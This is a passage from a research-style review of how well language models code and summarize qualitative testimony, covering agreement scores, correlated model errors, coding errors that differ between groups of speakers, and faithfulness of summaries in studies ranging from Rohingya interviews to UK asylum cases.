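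The models also generally agreed with each other more than the people agreed among themselves, but still poorly matched the emotions the authors reported. The human labellers were crowd workers with no joint training, and an emotion is harder to read than a stated wish, so trained coders of testimony should do better. But a researcher using the crowd workers' labels as the reference would have penalized the models for finding emotions that the authors themselves reported.

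### What a 99% score can show

A model can also have high overall agreement and still get nearly every answer of one kind wrong. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 models on ContentBench, a set of 1,000 invented posts about academic research. Half of the posts form the core set, which is divided equally among five categories: sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, questions and descriptions of procedure. A model that mistook every sarcastic post for praise and got everything else right would score 80% on this set.

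Many models had roughly this weakness, catching on average 52% of the sarcastic posts in the core set and between 93% and 96% of each other category. The other 500 posts form a harder set. They are all sarcastic, and Haman selected them because an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had misread them. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, matched the reference labels on 76% of the core set and 4% of the harder set. In a consultation about AI, such a model might well code "Oh lovely, another reminder to ring the doctor" as satisfaction. That is worse than leaving the comment out, because it counts a dissatisfied speaker as satisfied.

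The ten best cheap models did not have this problem. They matched the reference labels on between 97% and almost 100% of all posts, and each could code 50,000 posts for between about $1 and $5. How much this proves depends on the reference labels, which no human coder produced. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts. Those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled them, and Haman kept a post only if all three labels matched. For the core set, the label also had to match the category Haman had asked the model to write. Finally, Haman read all 1,000 posts with their labels, looking for obvious mismatches. That check would catch gross errors, but it is much weaker than having people code the posts without seeing the labels, because a plausible label can easily influence how someone reads a post.

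Haman argues that the unanimity rule removes doubtful cases, so a mismatch is more likely to be the tested model's error. This is reasonable, and it avoids the problem of faulty human labels, but it also limits the benchmark to clear cases. The jury rejected only 18 of 518 candidates for the core set, so most of the clarity came from how the posts were written. Haman had asked for posts that make a single point and that a human reader would find easy. The carer, by contrast, made three points, one of which depends on the interviewer's question.

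Three unanimous models are also weaker evidence than three independent readers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs with trusted labels. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors, ρ, was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of judges:

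n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

On this measure, three judges from three companies provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time on those pairs. But on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, below the models' average of 71%.

These models were newer than ContentBench's jury and were doing a different task, but the problem looks general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, about double the baseline or more. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so a jury of better models would not necessarily be more independent.

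Unanimity among models also doesn't reliably predict how people will code real messages. When all five models in the study of teachers' messages assigned the same code, a human coder had assigned it only 63% of the time. Some of the other 37% may be human errors, but nobody could tell which from the models' agreement.

A score of 99% on ContentBench therefore shows that a cheap model can reproduce the judgement of three expensive ones on short, clear posts in English. Haman claims no more than this, and says that the results do not establish parity with trained human teams. A low score is arguably more informative than a high one. Llama's 4% is a good reason not to use it on testimony that may contain sarcasm, but a score of 99% is very little evidence of how well a model would code answers that make a careful reader hesitate.

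### The interpretive objection

Many qualitative researchers would reject this way of testing because they do not believe that a passage has one correct code. In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke distinguish three families of thematic analysis, which looks for patterns of meaning across a body of testimony. "Coding reliability" approaches use a fixed codebook and several coders, and treat agreement as a sign of quality. "Codebook" approaches also work from a structured list of codes but usually do not measure agreement. Reflexive analysis, which Braun and Clarke developed, has no codebook and uses the researcher's own experience as one of its tools.

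One of their examples is a study of foreign domestic helpers in Hong Kong. The researcher, Ho, had employed domestic helpers and had once been a junior nurse. He drew on both experiences to ask what the women he interviewed were leaving unsaid, then searched the interviews for accounts that supported or contradicted his ideas.

On this argument, the carer's words do not settle what she means by "Give me a straight answer". Someone who has nursed a parent may hear a woman who is tired of being passed between offices. A pharmacist may hear someone about to take a risk with a dose. Both readings fit the transcript, and each reader notices something the other would miss. Kappa would measure how similar the two readers are. Training together until it reached 0.9 would make them more alike, but neither would necessarily understand the carer better.

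This objection could also explain why models do best on concrete codes. Braun and Clarke argue that codebooks tend to produce superficial codes because several people have to apply them in the same way. A team that keeps revising its codebook until the coders agree could replace "depends who is asking" with "mentions a child". Agreement would rise because anyone can tell whether a transcript mentions a child, but the new code would no longer record what the carer wanted.

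Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, an open letter signed by 419 researchers from 32 countries, that reflexive analysis requires a person with a position of their own. They reject generative AI at every phase of the analysis, including initial coding. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice, and even a perfect accuracy score would not resolve those objections.

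Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, apply similar reasoning to Anthropic's study of some 81,000 people. They argue that good researchers tell readers about their own standpoint and how it may have shaped the findings. A model has no life history to disclose and cannot examine its own assumptions, but it is not neutral, because it can reproduce the dominant views in its training data and the views of its developers. They mainly criticize using a model as an interviewer, but the point about undisclosed assumptions applies equally to a model that codes the transcripts.

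### Replies, and the tasks they cover

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, argues that researchers should test what a person and a model can produce together, rather than ask whether the model understands. He repeated part of an experiment by Jowsey and other critics, who had given Microsoft's Copilot a whole set of interviews about parenting and mental health and one long prompt asking for every phase of a thematic analysis. In their experiment, Copilot found no themes for the practitioners and fabricated seven of the eight quotations it supplied.

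De Paoli used GPT-4o, divided the work into steps, and obtained 273 codes, each with a quotation. He checked 21 of the quotations and traced all of them to the interviews, which shows that much of the original failure came from the set-up. With a sample of 21, the fabrication rate could still be as high as about 13%, and tracing the quotations does not show that the codes were right.

The model had also shortened four of the 21 quotations. In one that De Paoli prints, a practitioner complains about the lack of provision for "childcare or school holidays or whatever". The model's version keeps "childcare" but drops "school holidays" without marking the cut. De Paoli considers this acceptable tightening, but in testimony about what a service should provide, dropping the holidays is an omission. The published human analysis also trimmed the remark but kept the holidays.

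De Paoli judges a model's results by whether they are close enough to a human analyst's. The deeper problem with this standard is that it again assumes the human analyst was right. Meeting the standard answers critics who say that a model cannot produce a competent-looking analysis, but not those who deny that resemblance to another analysis is evidence of quality.

Other replies concede more. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) oppose a blanket ban but want researchers to use the tools critically. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* proposes that models suggest alternative readings and look for cases that contradict an interpretation, while a person makes the final judgement. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh accepts the critics' worries about meaning and bias, and draws the line between AI-led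 and human-led analysis. None of these positions would justify a developer running a model over thousands of interviews and treating the output as a reflexive analysis.

But most coding for training targets is not reflexive analysis, and Braun and Clarke's classification includes other kinds. They write that codebook approaches work well for applied research with set questions and strict deadlines, where the material is often concrete and the people who commissioned the work need a summary they can act on. Many public consultations fit that description. Refusing the tools also has a drawback, because without machine coding, often nobody will read most of a set of 80,000 interviews. Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* argues that shutting the tools out affects whose experiences institutions hear about.

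How much the interpretive objection applies to a code depends on what the coder has to decide. Whether the carer mentioned medicines is a matter of fact that trained people will rarely get wrong, so agreement with them is good evidence that the code is right, and the objection hardly applies.

The transcript also provides a check on whether she made an exception for her son, because it rules out some answers. A code saying that she wanted the same treatment for everybody would be wrong, whatever the reader's background. The weak point here is the model's agreement with human coders. Because exceptions are rare, a developer needs to know the model's sensitivity for that code as well as its overall agreement.

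It is harder to tell whether she meant her son as an example of a general rule about age. She may not have thought about it. Two careful coders could disagree without either making a mistake, and agreement between them might reflect only a convention they had adopted in training. The expert strongly preferred human coding where a purpose was implied, which is a reason to have people read these passages, though this preference comes from one expert and one codebook. Asking the carer what she meant would be better still.

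The objection is strongest against inductive coding and the writing of principles. Someone has to decide whether "depends who is asking" should be a code, and whether the carer's remark belongs under child safety, parental authority or honesty about doubt. A model can suggest all three, but each would lead a developer to write a different rule. No one can tell from an agreement score which rule the carer would recognize as hers.

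## Coding errors that differ from one group of speakers to another

An agreement score also averages over everyone who testified, but developers often want to compare groups, for example to see whether parents want stricter rules than other users do. The number of errors then matters less than whose testimony they affect. If a model misses more of what one group says than of what another says, its errors are differential, and they can make the groups appear to differ when they do not.

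Suppose 20% of each of two equally sized groups want an AI model to treat teenagers differently. A coder identifies 90% of these people in group A and 60% in group B, and never applies the code to anyone else. It will report that 18% of group A and 12% of group B hold the view. It misclassifies 2% of group A and 8% of group B, so its overall accuracy is 95%. Its kappa is 0.83, which counts as almost perfect agreement.

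| | Group A | Group B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 20% | 20% | – |
| Reported by a coder that catches 75% in both groups | 15% | 15% | 95% |
| Reported by a coder that catches 90% in A and 60% in B | 18% | 12% | 95% |

The two coders have the same accuracy and the same kappa, but only one of them reports a difference between the groups that doesn't exist. That error could easily affect a training target. If a developer had decided to include any view that at least 15% of each group shared, they would include this one if they used the first coder's results, but not the second's.

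When a coder's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are the same in both groups, its errors have a predictable effect:

reported difference = true difference × (Se + Sp − 1)

For any coder better than chance, the multiplier is more than 0 and at most 1, so equal error shrinks a real difference but doesn't create one where none exists. For example, if the true shares were 20% and 10%, a coder that caught 75% of the speakers who held the view in both groups would report 15% and 7.5%. If sensitivity or specificity depends on the group, the formula no longer holds, and the error can create, hide or reverse a difference. If 24% of group B held the view, the second coder would reverse the difference by reporting 14.4% for group B and 18% for group A.

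Random mistakes can also produce a difference between groups in a small sample, but that difference shrinks as more people testify. A difference caused by differential error persists, and a larger sample makes it look more convincing. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap as large as 18% versus 12% would have about a 2 in 10,000 chance of arising by luck, according to a standard test.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that such errors can bias results even when accuracy is high. It lists worse performance on particular linguistic styles as one possible cause. Some people would state the carer's exception as a rule ("It should depend on age"), while others would say, as she did, "Not my son." If a model recognizes rules more easily than remarks about relatives, it will find fewer exceptions in any group that tends to talk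 the way she does. Removing names and demographic details from the transcripts would not prevent this, because the difference is in the wording.

### Interviews with Rohingya refugees

The clearest evidence that coding errors in interviews differ between groups of speakers comes from Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*. They analysed 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews by hand. The study used 19 of their codes, which covered concrete ambitions such as a child becoming a doctor, less tangible hopes such as a life with dignity, and what parents could do to achieve them.

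In the preprint, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 applied the same codes. The models were given detailed instructions and four worked examples for each code, and had to explain their reasoning. All three are now very old. Ashwin and colleagues published the final version in the August 2026 issue of *Sociological Methods & Research*. Its keywords also include Llama 3, which is outdated too.

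To measure bias, the team calculated each model's errors against the sociologists' codes and regressed those errors on the speakers' characteristics, such as refugee status, gender and education. They then used an F-test to check whether the characteristics jointly predicted the errors better than chance. For the language models, they did on many of the 19 codes.

Although GPT-3.5 matched the sociologists on 91% of decisions, its errors changed the findings. In the sociologists' coding, refugees were more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their child, and the child's gender made no clear difference. In GPT-3.5's coding, the gap between the groups disappeared, and parents seemed to have lower ambitions for sons. A larger sample, coded by a more accurate method, weakly suggested the opposite about sons. GPT-3.5 also exaggerated the ratio of secular to religious hopes,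 which was about 1.2 to 1 in the sociologists' coding and about 3 to 1 in the model's.

Ashwin and colleagues found a more accurate method, which was to train a small classifier for each code. They converted the answers into numbers, for instance by counting words, and trained simple statistical models to predict the sociologists' labels. On 200 interviews set aside for testing, these classifiers were right 97% of the time. Only one of the 19 codes showed evidence of bias, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

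The classifiers probably did better partly because they were trained on interviews with the same population they had to code. They could learn how parents in Cox's Bazar express a low ambition and how rare each code was. The language models applied most of the codes too often, which Ashwin and colleagues compare to bringing preconceptions to the interviews. The test was uneven, though, because the classifiers could learn from hundreds of coded interviews and the language models saw only four examples per code. The result is therefore better evidence for training on local human codes than for using simple models. A language model fine-tuned on the same interviews might have done as well.

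Translation may also have contributed. The models received all the testimony in machine-translated English, and interviews held in Rohingya had first been translated into Bengali, which could have removed more meaning from what refugees said. But translation cannot be the whole explanation, because the classifiers used the same translations and showed little sign of bias.

### High agreement with different patterns

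Ashwin and colleagues expected these problems to continue as models improved, and more recent evidence partly supports that expectation. *High Agreement, Different Stories* (Soria, 2026) compared eight models with human coders on 3,200 open-ended answers from the UC Berkeley Social Networks Study. The comparison involved more than 19,000 coding decisions, and the questions included why people had moved house and how they made friends.

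For individual categories, the models agreed with the human consensus 82% to 97% of the time. But even the best model reproduced the full set of human codes for fewer than 60% of the answers, and the models assigned 67% more categories per answer than people did. The models agreed less with the human coders on answers from some demographic groups. This gap shrank but did not disappear when Soria controlled for how long, clear and unusual the answers were.

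Wrongly adding codes can distort a comparison as badly as missing them. Suppose graduates write longer answers than other people, and a model wrongly adds a theme to 10% of long answers and 2% of short ones. A theme that nobody raised would then appear to concern mainly graduates.

The models in Soria's study reproduced the overall results of the human coding fairly well. Their rankings of the most common categories correlated with the human rankings at 0.75, and they did especially well on questions about concrete behaviour. Comparisons between demographic groups were less reliable. The best models agreed with the human coding on the direction of roughly 80% of demographic patterns, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the reversed patterns may have been too small to matter. Still, Soria concludes that the extra codes can lead researchers to report patterns that the human coding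 does not support.

Language models often seem to assign too many codes to survey responses, although GPT-4o's errors were mostly omissions when it labelled teachers' messages. *Scaling Open-Ended Survey Coding* found that all 21 models it tested assigned codes too freely, with precision 40 to 50 percentage points below sensitivity. With a gap that large, a model that identified 90% of the true cases would be wrong at least half the time when it applied a code. In *Model Diversity Over Model Size*, Soria attributes the problem mainly to ambiguous categories, where models tend to answer "yes" when unsure, and proposes accepting a code only when several models all assign it.

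Requiring all models to agree should reduce insertions, but it could widen a gap in omissions between groups. If three models had the sensitivities in the opening example and made independent errors, all three would catch a true case 73% of the time in group A and 22% of the time in group B. Real models share many of their errors, so sensitivity would fall less than this, but it would still fall more for group B.

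### How often the conclusion changes

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often coding by language models would lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. They took 37 coding tasks from published social science data and formed 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing how common a label was in two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis first with human labels and then with labels from 18 models, using at least five prompts for each task.

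| Source of labels | Found a difference where human labels showed none | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% |

With random labels, the test missed almost every real difference between groups and found false ones only at close to the roughly 5% rate it allows. With the language models' labels, it missed far fewer real differences but found more than three times as many false ones. Random errors alone would not produce that many, so the models' errors must often have been related to the groups. On several tasks, the models' labels also led to more wrong conclusions than randomly placed errors would at the same F1 score.

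Baumann and colleagues add the three error rates and divide by two to get one figure for each model, which is about 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for the smallest models. Higher accuracy reduced the risk of error but did not remove it. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still gave the wrong conclusion half the time. High agreement between human coders did not predict more reliable results.

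These rates may overstate the errors in comparisons between speakers. About half the hypotheses split the texts by whether they contained a certain keyword, and a model that relies on that keyword to assign labels will make different errors in the two groups. Some conclusions also changed only because a result moved from just below the threshold for statistical significance to just above it. When the human labels gave a result just short of significance, the models' false alarm rate approached 70%. But errors remained common well away from the threshold. The models are also at least a generation behind those of 2026.

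The choice of model and prompt mattered a great deal. At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none, and at least one reversed the direction of the difference, with a significant result, for 68% of the real differences. Baumann and colleagues call wrong conclusions that result from such choices "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intends them. The 94% is high partly because anyone who tries 90 or more combinations will probably get a false positive somewhere. The 26% in the table is a better guide to the risk for someone who picks a reasonable model and prompt and runs them once. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes the related point that each model has its own pattern of errors, so the choice of model may affect which groups the errors favour.

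A study of newer models is much more reassuring. *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?* (Hudde and Taflinger, 2026), a discussion paper from the German research cluster ECONtribute, used answers from 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 about whether they would date a supporter of a particular party, usually the one they opposed. Hudde and Taflinger coded every answer with a 15-code scheme. Agreement with their coding, measured by kappa, was 0.65 and 0.66 for two student assistants and 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.5. Some cheaper models did worse than the students.

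Hudde and Taflinger then used the codes to predict how 1,060 of the respondents had rated dating profiles in an experiment. People whose answers showed they were unwilling to date across party lines rated profiles from the other party much lower than profiles with no party. Those who said it depended reacted moderately, and those who were willing hardly reacted at all. These estimates were almost identical whether the codes came from the researchers, students or models, including models with mediocre kappas.

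This result fits Baumann and colleagues' finding that the risk of a wrong conclusion falls as effects get larger, since the gap between willing and unwilling respondents was large. The prediction also used only four broad categories, so confusing two reasons for being unwilling lowered a model's kappa without affecting the estimate. A developer who only needs to know whether people broadly accept or reject something may therefore be fairly safe with a good model. The study does not show that comparisons between groups of speakers are safe. Hudde and Taflinger suggest using such codes to study differences by gender and education, but they did not test whether the models made more errors for some of these groups than others.

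### The person labelling and the person speaking

Other studies have looked for demographic bias in machine coding and found very little. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) used four datasets in which people had rated comments or emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the same texts with three prompts. The team then tested whether the models agreed more with raters of a particular gender, race or level of education.

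The differences were small and inconsistent. The models agreed slightly more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, and slightly more with non-white raters on one of the toxicity datasets. The probability of agreeing with one group over the other ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 means no preference. By far the strongest predictor of agreement was how much the human raters disagreed about a text. Brown and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when all raters give the same label and rises as their labels become more evenly divided. They conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also found that error rates were fairly similar across raters' demographic groups on three datasets, with no detectable difference on two of them.

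This evidence is worth taking seriously, although Brown and colleagues reduced each characteristic to two categories, such as white and non-white, which could hide differences within each category. It does not contradict the Rohingya study, because Brown and colleagues compared the people who labelled the texts, while Ashwin and colleagues compared the people who spoke them.

A coder can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. Suppose a man and a woman each read all the answers in the opening example and label every one correctly. The coder that catches 90% of cases in group A and 60% in group B will agree with each of them on 95% of answers. A comparison by the reader's gender would show no bias, even though the coder missed four times as many people in group B as in group A.

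The right comparison depends on whose opinion the data should record. When a developer asks people to rate answers or choose between them, the data should record the raters' opinions. If a judge model then replaces some of those raters, the results from Brown and colleagues are directly relevant and fairly encouraging. Interview data should record the speaker's opinion, and a model that agrees equally often with male and female coders may still code interviews with one gender less accurately than interviews with the other.

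Difficult texts may help to explain why coding errors differ between groups. In the rating studies, everyone judged texts from the same collection, so a hard text could lower a model's agreement with raters from any group. In a consultation, however, each person supplies their own text. If one group's answers are shorter, less direct or more unusual, more of them will be difficult, and the model will misread that group more often. Soria's finding that length, clarity and unusualness explained part of the demographic gap fits this account. Knowing the cause may help a developer fix the problem, but until they do, the model will undercount or overcount that group's views.

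## Faithfulness of a summary to one person's account

Summaries are harder to score than codes, because two summaries can be faithful to the same interview and have hardly a sentence in common. One person's account should be the easiest testimony for a model to summarize, because the model doesn't have to weigh that person's view against anyone else's. Errors in these summaries will probably also appear when a model condenses thousands of interviews.

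Suppose the interviewer asks the carer whether AI has ever let her down. "It told me once that two of Mum's tablets were fine together," she says, "and I think they probably weren't. She was sick all night. I was frightened to death. I'd still ask it, mind, as long as I've got the leaflet to check." Any of the sentences below could appear in a summary of that answer, and all of them are slightly wrong:

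| Failure | Sentence in the summary | What the carer said |
|---|---|---|
| Lost hedge | The model wrongly told her that two medicines were safe together. | She thinks they "probably weren't". |
| Lost condition | She would still ask it about medicines. | She would, if she had the leaflet to check. |
| Supplied cause | The combination made her mother sick. | Her mother was sick that night. |
| Flattened tone | The episode caused her some concern. | She was "frightened to death". |
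| Overgeneralization | AI gives people unsafe advice about medicines. | It happened to her once. |

These are all omissions, insertions or distortions, but they are harder to spot than an invented fact because each sentence stays close to the transcript. The cause added by the summary is the hardest to judge. The carer probably does blame the tablets, and most listeners would assume so, but she didn't say it, and people are sick in the night for many reasons. A developer who read only the summary would have a report that an AI model harmed someone, when the transcript contains only a suspicion.

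Tone matters to a training target because the strength of someone's feeling is often the only clue in an interview to which wishes they would give up if they had to. A summary that reports only "some concern" loses that clue, since the phrase could equally describe a minor complaint such as a misspelt name. Overgeneralization causes a different problem. Any rule for a model has to be broader than one woman's experience, so someone must decide how far to extend what she said. If the summarizing model has already extended it, nobody will notice that there was a decision to make.

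### Overgeneralization in scientific summaries

Of these failures, overgeneralization has probably been measured most carefully, although in scientific texts rather than testimony. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They called a conclusion generalized if it described a whole category instead of the people studied ("parental warmth is protective"), put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

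In one example, the original abstract's conclusion was that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added a claim of safety that was not in the quoted conclusion.

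Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. The summaries usually contained more:

| Model | Generalized summaries out of 100, plain request | The same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and across all the abstracts it roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test that explanation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, helped. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

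Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This offers limited reassurance, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained twice as many generalized conclusions as the originals, and the test may have been too small to confirm the difference.

This study also has a proper human baseline, the short summaries of medical articles that experts write for other clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. These were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain a generalized conclusion. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. So experts, at least, can shorten a text without broadening its claims. Press officers, who have reasons to make results sound exciting, might do no better than the models.

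The models are old, the latest dating from early 2025, and the definition of overgeneralization is strict. It counts a summary that changes "was associated with" to "is associated with", a difference many readers would hardly notice. But tense can matter a great deal in testimony. A summary that changes "it told me once" to "it tells her" turns a single event into a habit.

The scientific summaries rarely turned a description into a recommendation; at most 5% of those by the older models did. This may be more common in summaries of interviews about how AI should behave, because the speaker's wishes already sound like instructions. A model could easily turn "I don't want it telling me to ring the doctor" into "AI should not refer people to doctors", which is a much broader claim.

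### Life stories

A summary can lose more from a person's life story than from a medical abstract. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists on 154 interviews in which Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. Each interview ran to about 3,500 words, including the interviewer's questions. Because the interviews were confidential, the team used only models it could run on secure machines. These were small versions of Meta's Llama (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen (7 billion).

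Each model summarized every account five times, in five to seven sentences, and listed the speaker's core values. The team then looked for changes between account and summary in three ways. Software first measured how closely the wording and meaning of the summaries matched the speaker's own words. Next, it scored both texts for qualities such as how positive, powerful or warm the language was, and calculated the change:

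shift = 2(m − d) / (|m| + |d|)

Here d is the score for the speaker's account and m is the average score for the five summaries. If an account scored 0.50 for positive language and its summaries averaged 0.60, the shift would be 0.2 / 1.1, or about 0.18. A shift of zero would mean the summaries were, on average, as positive as the speaker's account.

Finally, the team added one sentence stating the speaker's race and gender to the prompt and generated more summaries. The interview stayed the same, so any consistent change in the list of values had to come from that sentence.

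The summaries reused about the same share of each group's words but did not preserve meaning equally well. Qwen's summaries were further in meaning from Black men's accounts than from any other group's. Both Llama models preserved the meaning of white men's accounts better than those of at least one other group. The models also made white men's stories more positive. When the prompt identified the speaker as a Black man, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among his values. The 8-billion-parameter Llama listed hard work more often for speakers identified as white men and less often for those identified as white women.

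Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that many of these shifts are small and that some of the models may be good enough for practical use. The individual errors are more worrying. One man described doing well at school before family circumstances contributed to an addiction, and a model wrote that his entire life had revolved around addiction. A Black interviewee described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, and a model summarized this as "hatred for white people", which the interviewee had not expressed.

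Three psychology students who were already working with the interviews read eight of them in full and rated the summaries. The larger Llama averaged 3.12 for accuracy and the other two models 2.71, on a scale where 4 means everything is correct and 2 means the summary misrepresents details. The students often noted that the models left out or glossed over painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death, and another mentioned a father's murder matter-of-factly. One woman had talked at length about being molested as a child, but the summaries did not mention it.

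Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the models to avoid that subject. They also point out that language models tend to give stories happy endings, which could explain why resilience and personal growth were among the most common values. The prompt's instruction to focus on how the person finds meaning in life probably contributed too, since it encourages an uplifting answer. A developer who asked for a summary of what each person hopes to get from AI could easily introduce the same slant.

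The study doesn't show how often the models omitted something important, because the team had to discard the students' answers about completeness. The students thought the summaries covered the whole interview rather than one part of it. The study also has no human baseline, because nobody rated summaries written by people.

Subbiah and colleagues print one human summary beside a summary by the larger Llama. In the human version, a woman grows up with parents who struggle for money and two brothers with severe health problems. She finds the training for her first job so overwhelming that she doesn't take it. In Llama's version, she has a happy and relatively simple childhood and excels as a secretary. The human summary is much longer, however, so Llama may have left out some of these details for lack of space.

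### Interviews with Rape Crisis activists

A commercial product, ChatGPT Edu, had trouble with a subtler kind of content. *Can AI understand feminist discourse?* (Mulcahy and Whittingdale, 2026) describes its use in an oral history of the Rape Crisis movement, which supports survivors of sexual violence in England and Wales. The archive wanted a 250-word summary of every half hour of recording. Writing these by hand took about two days per interview, so with the interviewees' consent the two researchers had ChatGPT draft 17 summaries, which they checked against the transcripts.

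ChatGPT's drafts were very good on facts such as birthplaces, schools and parents' jobs, but weaker on ideas. In one passage, an activist explained why Rape Crisis centres need specialist services for women of colour. In ChatGPT's summary, she described context as everything and shifted attention from identity alone to "the social crossroads where harm is produced". In their version, the researchers named racism, misogyny, patriarchy, capitalism and the family as parts of the system in which rape occurs. They also named intersectionality, the idea that different forms of disadvantage combine, which ChatGPT had reduced to a crossroads. The words "intersectionality" and "intersectional" occur 47 times in that interview.

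ChatGPT's sentence is so vague that it is hard to point to anything false in it, but it omits the activist's explanation of what causes the harm. The summaries were meant partly to help people search the archive, but the summary of this passage does not contain the word that a researcher would probably search for.

Mulcahy and Whittingdale blame bias in the material ChatGPT learned from. They may be right, but a general preference for smooth, abstract phrasing would produce the same sentence, and one printed example isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct. The comparison also doesn't give a human error rate, because the researchers treated their own summaries as the standard and nobody judged both versions without knowing who had written them. Still, they had spent three years on the project, and their complaint is specific enough to take seriously.

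### Asylum interviews

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a language model to summarize interviews in which claimants explain why they need protection. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and the summary is meant to help the official deciding the case find information in them. Small changes to an account could do a lot of damage to a claim. If a claimant said that soldiers came "in March, I think" and the summary stated March as fact, a document dated April would seem to contradict him.

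The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a pilot that ran in two phases between May and October 2024. Specialists read every summary before a decision-maker could use it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or missing information. Decision-makers who had the remaining summaries reviewed transcripts an average of 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group. In a survey with 26 usable responses, 77% of decision-makers felt that the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they gave the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in them.

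The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions and found no sign that the tool had made them better or worse. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they considered faulty, so the pilot shows very little about what happens when a decision-maker receives a faulty one, which is the main risk once nobody checks every summary.

The Home Office extended the tool to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026. In October, the digital rights group Open Rights Group published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on parliamentary answers, ministers' letters and freedom of information responses. It identifies the model as GPT-4o, which is more than two years old.

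Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports from the disclosures that 139 passed and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22%. The other 19 had neither result, perhaps because the reviewers flagged them for a second look. A second review covered 56 summaries, of which 30 failed. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (Electronic Immigration Network) quotes the group's conclusion that between 15% and 22% of the sample was unfit for use, depending on which review is counted.

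The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced in those months. Open Rights Group and Illingworth estimate about 70,000 cases from the usual caseload, which would mean that specialists checked about 0.3% of summaries. If the sample was typical, between 10,000 and 16,000 summaries would have failed the same checks. The Home Office has not published how it chose the 203 summaries in the sample, so nobody outside the department knows whether they were typical.

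The new failure rate and the pilot's 9% rest on different standards, though Open Rights Group treats the new rate as much worse. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. Since the rollout, according to a Home Office response that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency with the facts. The form also has a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not fail a summary.

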